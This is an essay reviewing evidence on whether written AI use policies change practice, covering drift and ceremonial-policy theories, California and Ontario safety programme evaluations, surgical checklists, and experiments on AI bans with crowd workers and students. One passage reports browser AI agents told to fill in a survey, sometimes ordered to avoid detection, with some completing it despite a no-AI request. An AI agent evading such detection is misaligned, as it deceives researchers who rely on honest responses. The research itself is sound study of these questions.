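The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the space shuttle Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew, and a presidential commission reported that managers under schedule pressure had broken internal rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls choosing the three most controversial of these apparent violations for close study. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three complied fully with NASA's rules, and she discarded her hypothesis.

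Vaughan called what happened at NASA the normalisation of deviance. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers recorded the problem, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. In a passage that the University of Chicago Press reproduces, Vaughan writes that the damage "was redefined as an acceptable risk". Each acceptance then became the standard for the next review, so NASA could have enforced its rules more strictly and still have launched.

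Vaughan (1998) argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that people who believe they are complying with a rule have no penalty to weigh. Regulators, however, often assume that managers break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. But she also cites surveys in which the threat of punishment had some effect in some situations.

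A team might find a wrong date in 2 per cent of its AI-drafted letters and, because no client has complained, record that rate as acceptable. If the rate later reached 3 per cent, the team would compare it with 2 per cent rather than with zero. If Vaughan's theory applies, the tolerated error rate in such records should rise after each harmless mistake, and staff who depart from the policy should sincerely say that what they do is allowed. The University of Melbourne survey counts somewhat against the second prediction, because almost half of employees admitted to breaking company policy on AI, so they evidently still know that they are breaking a rule.

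### Policies written for outsiders

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many of an organisation's offices, plans and policies reflect what society expects a proper organisation to have, more than what its work requires. This questions the safety theories' assumption that someone wanted people to follow the rules. An organisation without these offices, plans and policies looks negligent and may lose funding or customers. Following all of them would be costly, and some conflict with each other or with the work, so the organisation adopts them and leaves daily practice much as it was. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers maintain it by not inspecting the work too closely and by trusting that everyone is acting in good faith, so it can happen without anyone being cynical.

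On this view, outside demands should predict when an organisation adopts an AI use policy better than its own AI use or incidents do. The California courts that had to adopt a policy by a set date fit this prediction only trivially, because they had no choice. Whether organisations check compliance after adoption is a more telling test, since those with decoupled policies should make little effort to do so. An employer that adopted a policy without outside pressure and then checked a sample of AI-assisted letters every month would be a counterexample.

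Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two gaps in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, the organisation has a rule and people don't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rule but the rule does little to achieve its goal, as when Maria compares a letter with a file that already contains the AI's mistake. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common, because outsiders increasingly want proof that organisations carry out their policies, and it is easier to prove that people completed a procedure than that the procedure works. If they are right, organisations under heavy scrutiny will have excellent records of AI training and review, but their staff will catch no more planted errors than staff elsewhere.

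Laws can encourage a gap between written rules and daily practice. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination without saying clearly what an employer had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules to show that they were complying. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they were effective. Laws that require "reasonable" care with AI are similarly vague, so Edelman's theory suggests that employers will respond with committees and policies, and that courts will give a policy credit whether or not anyone followed it. If courts routinely asked for usage logs and records of actual checks, that would show that the theory doesn't apply to AI policies.

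Audits may not close the gap. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control system instead of the work itself. A document is easier to inspect than an employee's attention. The work may then continue unchanged, or people may reshape it around whatever the auditors count. Something like this happened at the Chinese medical-device company that counted queries to its AI assistant, where some employees sent exactly the required 200. A compulsory box labelled "I have checked this output" would be easy to audit, but Power's argument implies that nearly everyone would tick it and hardly change how long they spend reading. An employer could test this by comparing how long documents stay open before and after adding the box.

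Other policies concern things that nobody yet knows how to do. Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes "fantasy documents", such as plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea or recovering from a nuclear war. The planners had little or no relevant experience, so they made their plans plausible by likening the unknown event to a familiar one, and they may well have believed in them. A clause that makes one employee responsible for supervising an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour could be a similar fantasy if its author imagined the agent as a junior colleague. Such a clause would probably fail in the first realistic drill, unlike a clause about blocking a website, which IT departments have done for decades.

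In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what people do in the name of safety, such as meetings, forms, training and audits, from whether the operation actually avoids hurting anyone. They call the first "safety work" and the second "the safety of work". Safety work can persist without making the operation safer because it also reassures managers and shows outsiders that the organisation cares. It is compliance theatre when it only shows outsiders that a rule is in force and has no effect on the risk. To test for this, an employer could drop its quarterly AI declaration for half its teams, chosen at random, and compare how many planted errors each half catches. If the teams without the declaration caught fewer, the declaration was helping to reduce the risk.

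### Objections to both accounts

The safety theories can make deviating from rules sound wiser than it is. Mascini recalls the 1999 accident at a nuclear plant in Tokai, Japan, which caused 49 casualties. Workers had poured uranium into a tank with a bucket, although the official rule was to move it through pipes. The conclusion afterwards was that following the rule would have prevented the accident. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes the double bind workers face. They can fail to adapt a procedure when the situation requires it, or adapt it and get it wrong.

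The risk of adapting a rule badly may be greater with AI than in most trades. Road workers and pilots draw on years of experience with equipment that changes slowly. Maria's assistant may behave differently after an update, and she may never hear about the mistakes she missed. Her expertise in claims doesn't make her a good judge of when the assistant's output is safe to send unread. But the person who wrote the rule may know the assistant no better, so her inexperience is a weak reason to trust the written rule instead.

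A more serious weakness of the drift theories is that investigators usually look for drift after an accident. Rasmussen himself warned that it is then easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and drift is just as easy to find. Shortcuts in the team that had the accident prove little unless researchers also count shortcuts in comparable teams that had no accident. Even in the Black Hawk case, Leveson and colleagues infer the gradual evolution of the handover practice from its convenience. In a student thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, Bisbey (2014) noted a lack of empirical research on practical drift twenty years after the shootdown. Researchers can do better with AI use policies, because much of the work leaves logs and they can start measuring before anything goes wrong.

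A policy adopted for show can later be put into practice. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country whose staff had adopted a new budgeting method for show. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the method. The newcomers believed in it, and once there were enough of them, the agency began to use it in earnest. Similarly, an AI compliance officer whom a company appoints to please a client might take the job seriously.

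Courts can also hold an organisation to its written promises. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided that an employee manual's promise to dismiss people only for good cause could bind the company, unless the manual contained a clear and prominent disclaimer. By analogy, a rejected job applicant could cite an AI use policy that promises human review of every decision, whatever the company intended. So a policy that isn't enforced in its first year may still matter later. This legal risk also gives companies a reason to write vaguer policies.

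### Telling drift from ceremony

Two years after an AI use policy takes effect, it can have a clear text that few people follow. Staff may have gradually stopped following it, the organization may have adopted it only for show, or the rule may have been sincere but impossible to follow. These cases can look identical, but they differ in how the policy began and in what managers do when they learn about violations.

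| What to observe | Practical drift | A sincere but unworkable rule | A policy never meant to be followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in the first weeks | High, then slowly falling | Low wherever the rule clashes with the work | Low, or high only until staff notice that nobody checks |
| What the organisation provided at the start | Approved tools, time and somebody to check | Too little, by misjudgement | Hardly anything beyond the text |
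| What managers do on learning of violations | Try to restore the practice | Change the rule or the tools | Nothing, or issue another document |

Compliance in the first weeks is the most informative of these observations, because practice can only drift away from a rule that people once followed. But staff may obey a ceremonial rule for a month out of caution, and the later fall in compliance can then look like drift. The speed and pattern of the fall help distinguish the two. Drift should be gradual and vary between teams, depending on their workload and the shortcuts they discover. If staff are instead finding out that nobody checks, compliance should drop quickly and in most teams at once.

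Researchers could distinguish an unworkable rule from a ceremonial one by showing managers solid evidence of violations and seeing how they respond. Managers who wanted the rule to work have a reason to fix it, while those who only needed the document have little reason to act. This test would not detect means–ends decoupling, in which people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose, so a study would still need planted errors or another direct measure of harm.

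If nobody measured compliance early on, records from the time can partly make up for it. Budgets and emails from the month of adoption may show whether anyone planned to pay for the approved tools or to check the output. Vaughan used records from the time to reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions about the shuttle's boosters. She could do this only because a presidential commission had forced NASA to hand over its files, and the National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of them.

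## Evaluations of written safety programmes and checklists

If daily practice so often departs from written rules, requiring organisations to write more rules may not make anyone safer. Workplace safety and surgery are good fields for testing this, because governments have required written programmes or checklists there on a large scale, and insurers, regulators and hospitals were already counting injuries and deaths. None of this evidence comes from AI use policies, so it applies to them only by analogy.

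### California's written safety programme

Since 1991 California has required every employer to have an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The City and County of San Francisco's *Injury and Illness Prevention Program* lists eight elements that the written version must cover: responsibility, compliance, communication, hazard assessment, accident investigation, hazard correction, training and record-keeping. Employers must also do what the document describes, such as surveying the workplace for hazards, fixing them and training staff. The page offers a model programme, so a small firm could complete the document in an afternoon without thinking much about its own hazards.

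John Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested whether the rule prevented injuries in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012). They found no clear effect on the statewide death rate, according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* (2012). But many other things affect that rate, and it would hardly change if only some employers took the rule seriously. The study's results for workplaces that the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had inspected are more informative, because inspectors recorded which parts of the rule each employer had broken.

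RAND ran two tests on these workplaces, which Mendeloff explained to Insurance Journal (2012). The first compared employers' injury records from before the inspection. If the programme prevents injuries, employers that were breaking the rule should have had worse records than employers that were following it. The second examined whether injuries fell after an employer received a citation, the formal notice of a violation, since the employer would presumably then fix the problem.

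The injury figures came from three sources. The first was a set of injury rates that Cal/OSHA had from an annual collection covering about 80,000 companies. The second was employers' first reports of injuries, which insurers pass on to the state. RAND divided the number of reports by the number of employees at each company. The third was a score from the insurers' rating bureau that shows whether a workplace has more or fewer injuries than is normal for its kind. Any one of these sources could miss injuries, but an employer that leaves an injury out of its own records may still have to report it to an insurer.

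The results depended on what the inspector had cited. Inspectors found violations of the rule in about a quarter of inspections, and in most of those they cited only the lack of a written programme.

| What the inspector cited | Share of all inspections | Injury record before | Injuries in the two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of a written programme | About 20% | No worse than at compliant workplaces | No effect |
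| Failure to train workers, find and fix hazards, or investigate injuries | About 5% | Worse | Down by more than 20% |

A decrease of that size means about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees, and preventing an injury is worth $15,000 to $50,000 by most estimates. The study covered inspections up to 2006 in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, so it doesn't show how the rule affected farms and building sites.

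Workplaces without the document had no worse records than workplaces with it. This may be partly because a small firm can work safely without writing down how. The "compliant" group also probably included many employers who had the document but did little of what it described. *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced*, in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that Cal/OSHA's leaders told the researchers that inspectors usually read the employer's document and went no further. Mendeloff called this "superficial compliance" and thought it the main reason the programme's effect on safety was real but small. He wouldn't describe the whole scheme as a paper programme, but said that "there is some of that". Len Welsh, a former head of Cal/OSHA, defended the programme in a later article in Insurance Journal (2012) and disputed that the study showed too little inspection.

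Employers risked little by ignoring the rule. The median penalty for having no written programme was $140, and the yearly chance of an inspection had fallen by almost half since 1991. Employers first inspected in later years were no more likely to comply than those first inspected in earlier years. After a first inspection, compliance with the requirements for a written document, documented hazard surveys and training improved substantially. Inspectors therefore seem to have taught or frightened employers into complying when the rule alone had not, though the paperwork was presumably the easiest part to improve.

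Employers had also worried that a written programme would make it easier for inspectors to accuse them of breaking the law wilfully. Cal/OSHA cited wilful violations 31 times in more than 55,000 inspections over 17 years, or about once in every 1,800. Companies that keep their AI use policies vague because of a similar worry may be overestimating the danger from regulators, although California's figures don't cover private lawsuits.

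### Would injuries have fallen anyway?

In RAND's first test, employers cited for failing to train, survey or investigate had worse injury records before they were cited, which supports the programme but makes the second test harder to interpret. Some of them had probably just had a bad year, so regression to the mean would have lowered their injuries even without a citation.

Made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose workplaces with 100 employees average four injuries a year, and inspectors cite a group that averaged five. If half the excess was bad luck, the group would average 4.5 the next year, a fall of 10 per cent with no change in safety. If all of it was bad luck, injuries would fall by 20 per cent, which is nearly the whole effect that RAND found.

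The flat injury rate among employers cited only for lacking the document doesn't settle this. Their initial injury rates weren't unusually high, so regression to the mean would not have lowered them. Inspectors also often visit because somebody has just been hurt, and managers may take more care after an accident even without a citation. An inspector who discovers that nobody trained the staff has looked more closely than one who asks for a document, so the employer may have fixed other hazards found during the visit.

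Luck is unlikely to explain everything, because failing to train people is a lasting condition that could plausibly cause a lasting bad record. But the figure of more than 20 per cent is better read as an upper estimate of what these parts of the programme achieve. To separate the two explanations, researchers could follow workplaces with equally bad records where an equally thorough inspector found nothing wrong with the training.

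### Programmes that employers choose to join

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has tried to get employers to organise safety work by giving a 5 per cent discount on workers' compensation insurance to firms with a certified safety committee of managers and employees. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that the firms most likely to join were large, had high injury rates, worked in dangerous industries and had no union.

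If firms with high injury rates join, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's effect. In an earlier working paper, also called *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) addressed this by estimating each firm's probability of joining and comparing participants with non-participants that had been about equally likely to join. Injuries fell no more among participants than among these non-participants.

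Liu and colleagues then compared participating firms with each other, using state audits of how well their committees met the requirements. Injury rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied poorly, and they did fall at firms that had trained their committee members as the programme required. They conclude that the programme probably works where firms carry it out, but that too few did for any overall effect to show.

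That is arithmetically plausible. If a fifth of firms comply and compliance cuts their injuries by 20 per cent, injuries across all participants fall by only 4 per cent, which a study could easily miss. But firms that train a committee may also be better managed in other ways, and matching participants with non-participants does not control for differences among participants. The overall null result is therefore more reliable than the apparent benefit of training. It is also more relevant to a state deciding whether to pay for certificates.

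Ontario's more recent scheme, the Health and Safety Excellence program, began in November 2019. Firms choose safety topics for an action plan and receive insurance rebates if they complete and validate them within a year. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 1,680 participating firms one to one with similar firms that never enrolled. It compared how the rate of lost-time injuries, those that keep a worker off the job beyond the day of the injury, changed in each group over up to four years.

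Enrolling had no statistically significant effect on lost-time injuries overall. When Sivaraj and colleagues left out COVID-19 cases, firms that enrolled in the first five months had 9 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison firms' trend implied, and those that enrolled in the following year had 11 per cent fewer. Manufacturers showed the largest difference, with 19 per cent fewer. Enrolling had no clear effect in construction, health care or firms with fewer than 100 employees.

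Firms that completed at least one action plan had 9 per cent fewer non-COVID injuries overall and 14 per cent fewer in the fourth year. Sivaraj and colleagues see a stronger signal in these firms, but the reductions are no larger than those for all enrolled firms, and the earliest group as a whole had a 15 per cent reduction in its fourth year. The published figures give little reason to think that completing a plan added much to the effect of enrolling, if enrolling had one. Sivaraj and colleagues acknowledge that careful firms may be more likely to volunteer.

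Some of the improvement may also come from how firms handle claims rather than from fewer injuries. If a firm gives an injured worker light duties the next morning, no time is lost and the injury is not counted. Sivaraj and colleagues think firms may have learnt to do this, and point to a similar pattern in an Alberta programme.

Firms that had already taken part in an older safety scheme showed no significant reduction, while newcomers had 16 per cent fewer lost-time injuries in the fourth year. The experienced firms probably already followed many of the required practices. An AI use policy may likewise achieve most in organisations that have no habits of checking or data protection, provided they have the staff and money to carry it out.

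Sivaraj and colleagues summarise evaluations of certified safety-management systems, which report widely varying results. For one standard, OHSAS 18001, the estimated reduction in accidents or injuries was 1.5 per cent in Spain, 15 per cent in Denmark and 20 to 24 per cent in the United States. Canadian studies of another certificate found reductions of 12 to 28 per cent. Most of these studies begin once a firm has earned its certificate, so they leave out firms that started but gave up before certification.

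The review of 100 workplace safety studies by Dyreborg and colleagues is consistent with these modest and uneven effects. It found that regulation helps to prevent accidents, but less than physical changes such as machine guards, which work best when nobody has to decide to use them. Enforcement worked more consistently than regulation, but its effects were smaller. Training was ineffective on its own, which is a reason not to conclude from California and Pennsylvania that a training course is enough. The firms that did well there used training as one part of a wider programme.

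### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is much more specific than any of these programmes. Its 19 items fit on one page, and the operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms who the patient is and where to cut, checks that antibiotics were given on time, and counts the sponges and needles.

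In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Gawande and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Five years later, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues studied checklist adoption across the province, where the health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The study compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after.

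| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither of Ontario's changes was statistically significant, but the sample was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, so a smaller benefit remains possible. If the fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

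Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist probably failed because hospitals did not actually use it. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but they had an incentive to say so, and ticking the boxes takes far less effort than stopping to talk. Leape also thought three months was too short for surgical teams to change how they work.

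Nobody watched the Ontario operations, so this can't be confirmed, but observers elsewhere have found such a gap. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013) reports observations of 294 operations. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87 per cent of operations, but communicated all the required information in only 55 per cent of those pauses. They attempted the final check, before the patient leaves, in 9 per cent of operations.

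However, if supporters of the checklist can attribute every disappointing result to staff not using it, no result could count against it unless somebody measures use independently. The 2009 study could also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison hospitals and staff knew that researchers were following their patients. The share of patients who received all six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent, and it would be surprising if that alone had nearly halved deaths. The checklist may have made nurses more willing to speak up, or something else may have improved at the same time. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

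A Norwegian trial avoids some of these problems. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant. The checklist itself therefore probably prevents complications when researchers and local staff introduce it carefully.

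Both earlier studies may be roughly right about different things. The eight-hospital study shows what can happen when a committed local team introduces a checklist, and the Ontario study shows what happened when a ministry required one. A mandate that doesn't get staff to use the checklist has failed, even if the checklist itself works. Emailing an AI use policy to all of a company's staff is closer to the Ontario mandate.

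### What carries over to AI use policies

California's results suggest that counting employers with AI use policies may reveal little about incidents. Surveys such as Littler's record whether employers have a policy. Cal/OSHA's inspectors checked for something similar, and RAND found no link between their answers and injuries. It would be more informative to ask whether staff have practised with the approved tools, whether anybody has looked at what they paste into chatbots and whether the organisation investigated its last incident. These questions correspond to the parts of California's rule that were linked to injuries.

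Near-perfect figures from a tick-box for checking AI drafts would be no more reassuring than the Ontario hospitals' reports of checklist use.

RAND also suggested a simple way to connect a written programme with practice: inspectors who find a hazard or an injury could ask the employer why the programme didn't prevent it. If a wrong figure reached one of Maria's clients at the insurance broker, her manager would have to identify the clause that should have prevented it, then find out whether Maria didn't know the clause, couldn't follow it, ignored it or followed it and the error still happened.

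Where workplace safety programmes seemed to work, injuries usually fell by about 10 to 25 per cent, and some of that fall was probably due to selection or luck. This is a rough guide to what an AI use policy might achieve, and there is no obvious reason to expect a rule about checking AI output to do much better. A rule against sharing confidential data might, because an employee who stops pasting client files into a public chatbot prevents a leak directly, while a hazard survey prevents injuries only if somebody then fixes the hazards it finds.

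A safety programme may also fail to cover new hazards. The designers of Ontario's Excellence program had not planned for a virus. They added pandemic topics in 2020, but the program's apparent benefit still shrank or vanished once COVID-19 cases were included. Policies written for chatbots may do equally little about AI agents that act on their own, even if organisations later add a paragraph about them.

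Other parts of the evidence apply less well to AI use policies. Hardly any employer expects an inspector to ask about its policy, so employers mostly lack the outside pressure behind California's improvements. They can partly replace it with their own monitoring, since they have usage logs and see their staff every day, whereas Cal/OSHA might not visit a workplace for decades.

The surgical checklist also rests on better knowledge of what works than an AI checklist would. Dyreborg and colleagues found that safety measures based on firm evidence about causes prevented more injuries. Surgeons already knew that giving antibiotics shortly before an incision prevents infections, but far less is known about which ways of checking AI output catch errors. Staff could therefore follow an AI checklist faithfully and still miss most mistakes, which would be means–ends decoupling.

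The setting also differs. A surgical team stops together at a fixed moment, and a nurse can notice that the surgeon has skipped an item, whereas Maria checks her letters alone and can send one unread. A send button that stays inactive until she and a colleague have compared the figures would be closer to the surgical pause.

Injuries are also much easier to count than AI incidents. A worker with a broken wrist knows it and has a reason to file a claim, while a client who receives a wrong figure may never find out. Without comparable records of AI incidents, nobody can repeat RAND's tests across thousands of employers. A large organisation could still run a version of RAND's first test internally. It would find out which teams had actually trained their staff and checked their output, then take a random sample of letters from each team and have someone who doesn't know which teams did so look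 for errors.

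## Experiments that test written instructions

Random assignment avoids the selection problems in most of those safety studies. Researchers have run a few randomised experiments on instructions about AI, mostly with online workers and students. They measured whether people used AI, whether they said they would, and how well they wrote prompts. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of whether an employer's AI use policy reduces incidents.

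### Asking crowd workers not to use AI

The closest experiment dates from July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily. In a first study, 168 workers received no instruction about AI, and about a third of their summaries appeared to come from a language model.

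Three weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned 720 new workers to nine groups, which combined three kinds of request with three levels of technical difficulty. Some workers got no request about AI. Others got an indirect request for the "best human generated responses possible" and a summary in their own words. The rest got a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring for it. To make copying harder, the researchers showed some workers the abstract as an image and disabled copying and pasting on the page for others.

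To measure AI use, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and summaries by OpenAI's models. The classifier gave each new summary a probability of being AI-written, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to estimate each group's AI use. Afterwards, they asked the workers whether they had used AI. In the table, the first figure in each cell is measured use and the second is the share of workers who admitted using AI.

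| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% / 15.8% | 21.5% / 10.4% | 24.1% / 4.9% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% / 13.2% | 19.8% / 6.6% | 19.3% / 3.6% |
| Direct request | 24.0% / 3.0% | 15.9% / 6.6% | 15.8% / 9.1% |

With no hurdle, measured use was 27.6 per cent without the direct request and 24.0 per cent with it. The confidence intervals overlap widely (21.0 to 34.6 per cent and 18.6 to 29.6 per cent), so this comparison alone can't show that the request had any effect. Adding a hurdle to the direct request brought measured use down to about 16 per cent, with an interval of roughly 12 to 20. That is more than 40 per cent lower than in the group with neither, but about one summary in six still looked AI-written.

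The effect of the request itself is clearer in a statistical model that uses all nine groups. In that model, the direct request and both hurdles each significantly reduced measured use. The indirect request reduced it by only 2 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A policy that asks staff to "exercise their own judgement" without mentioning AI is probably closer to the indirect request.

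The direct request combined a rule with a warning about monitoring. Veselovsky and colleagues had no group that got the rule without the warning, so their experiment can't separate their effects. An employer whose policy leaves out monitoring may see a smaller effect.

Forbidding AI reduced the quality of the summaries, as measured by the share of an abstract's essential keywords that each one kept. Summaries that looked AI-written kept 40 per cent of the keywords, and those that looked human-written kept 31 per cent. Among the human-looking summaries, the direct request lowered keyword retention by 6.2 per cent, possibly because workers who would otherwise have used a chatbot wrote the summary themselves without much enthusiasm. Keyword counts are only a rough guide to quality, because copying phrases from the original raises them.

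### What people admit

Where there was no hurdle, the direct request reduced the use workers admitted far more than their measured use. Admitted use fell by about four-fifths, from 15.8 per cent (interval 8.5 to 24.4) to 3.0 per cent (interval 0 to about 7), and the intervals do not overlap. Measured use fell by about an eighth.

Because the classifier makes mistakes, the researchers also looked for signs that leave little doubt that a worker used AI. These included blank lines that ChatGPT's website could add to copied text, and a finishing time too short for anyone to have read the abstract and typed a summary. The share of workers with such signs fell by about a third, from 10.9 to 7.1 per cent, which is also much less than the fall in admissions.

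Across the whole experiment, these signs showed that 31 workers had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it. They had little to lose by being honest, since the researchers had promised to pay them anyway and not to harm their standing on the website. An employee who could face discipline has a much stronger reason to keep quiet. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) treats undisclosed AI use at work as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who can't fully see what it does.

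Suppose the insurance broker bans public chatbots and surveys its staff before and after. If the staff behaved like the crowd workers, the survey would show chatbot use falling by 80 per cent when it had actually fallen by 13 per cent. Management might then decide that it didn't need to supply an approved tool or block public chatbots.

The result is fragile, though. Each group had about 80 people on average, so admissions fell from a dozen people to two or three. The pattern also reversed where the page disabled copying and pasting. There, more people admitted use after the direct request (9.1 per cent against 4.9), and measured use was lower. In an equally weighted average of the table's three columns, the direct request lowered admitted use by 40 per cent and measured use by 24 per cent. A written request can therefore distort what people admit, but the size and perhaps even the direction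 of the distortion depend on circumstances that nobody has worked out.

### A repeat in 2025

The only recent replication on online panels seems to be small. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants for suspected AI use if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, they flagged 4 of the 50 participants who were not asked to avoid AI, and none of the 50 who first saw a page asking them to agree to complete the survey without it.

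The fall from 8 per cent to zero is a difference of only four people and is not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin report a p-value of 0.97 after correcting for the study's other comparisons, and without the correction it would be about 0.12. The two groups took separate surveys, and Xu and Malkin do not describe assigning people to them at random. The repeat also provides little evidence about admissions, because every participant on Prolific denied using AI, including the four the researchers suspected.

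Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a larger and less carefully run marketplace, behaved quite differently. Xu and Malkin flagged 84 per cent of them for AI use when nothing was done to prevent it. They didn't test a request not to use AI there, but they did test disabling copy and paste. They estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of that group used AI, though by a different method, because the main sign of AI use was gone. About 29 per cent of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. Another 14 per cent had no record of keystrokes, which suggests that some people had switched off the code that blocked pasting.

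In February 2026 Xu and Malkin also told three AI agents that work in a web browser to fill in the survey, sometimes with an order to avoid detection. Without the request not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude completed the survey in 17 of 30 runs and Perplexity's agent in 21 of 30. With the request on the page, Claude completed none and Perplexity's agent completed seven. Google's Gemini refused every time, with or without the request. A written rule may therefore stop some agents even if the person who sent them ignores it, provided the agent reads the rule during the task. Newer versions could behave differently, and an AI use policy on the company intranet would not normally be on the page where the agent is working.

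### Students under a ban

A ban on AI worked almost perfectly in a supervised experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes in a computer lab to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Each time slot used two labs, and a random draw decided which one allowed AI. Staff told students the rule aloud and on screen and asked them to put their phones away. Two proctors in each lab had seating charts for noting violations.

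About 70 per cent of students in the AI-allowed labs used AI, compared with almost none in the other labs. The allowed group had a ChatGPT account already open in the browser, so some students may have used it more because it was convenient than because it was allowed. The near absence of AI use in the other labs was the combined effect of a clear rule, no phones and two people watching. The crowd workers also had a clear rule, but they were alone with their own computers, and 24 per cent of their summaries looked AI-written.

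Supervision didn't prevent every violation. After the essay, all the students took a test on which AI, notes and the internet were banned. Students from the AI-allowed labs broke these rules more often than the other students, by 9.6 percentage points according to the students' own reports and by 5.6 points (p = 0.076) according to the proctors. The ChatGPT tab may have tempted them, or being allowed to use AI on the essay may have made the ban on the test seem less serious. If an employer approves a chatbot for public documents, employees could similarly become more likely to use it for confidential ones.

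Even students who had permission under-reported some uses. ChatGPT logs show that 29 per cent of them used it to draft text, but only 17 per cent said so. For explaining concepts, which is easier to defend, the figures were proportionally closer, at 56 and 46 per cent. The students answered about a week later and may have forgotten details, although it isn't obvious why they would forget drafting more than explanations.

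Students who were banned from using AI also scored lower on the test straight afterwards, at 56.3 per cent, which was 7.2 percentage points below those who could use it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking on the test accounts for about a fifth of the difference. A week later, when no one could use AI, the gap was 3.9 points and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

Few colleges or companies would let researchers ban AI for a random half of their people for a whole term. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, give this as their reason for testing a ban in a hypothetical course. Between November 2023 and April 2024, they surveyed 595 students at a Norwegian business school. Each student was randomly assigned to read about an eight-week course whose professor either allowed or forbade ChatGPT,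 and then rated how likely they were to use it.

| Likely or very likely to use ChatGPT | Professor allows it | Professor forbids it | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 20.7 |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 37.2 |

In an anonymous survey, two-thirds of the men said they would probably break an explicit ban. Women with the best admission grades responded to the ban most strongly, while men responded about equally whatever their grades.

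If something similar happens at work, a ban could reduce careful use of AI more than careless use. Suppose half of a firm's AI use comes from careful people, who cause an incident in 0.5 per cent of uses, and half from careless people, who cause one in 1.5 per cent. A ban that stops 60 per cent of the careful use and 20 per cent of the careless use reduces total use by 40 per cent but incidents by only 30 per cent. This is only a possibility to check, because good grades are not the same as care with AI.

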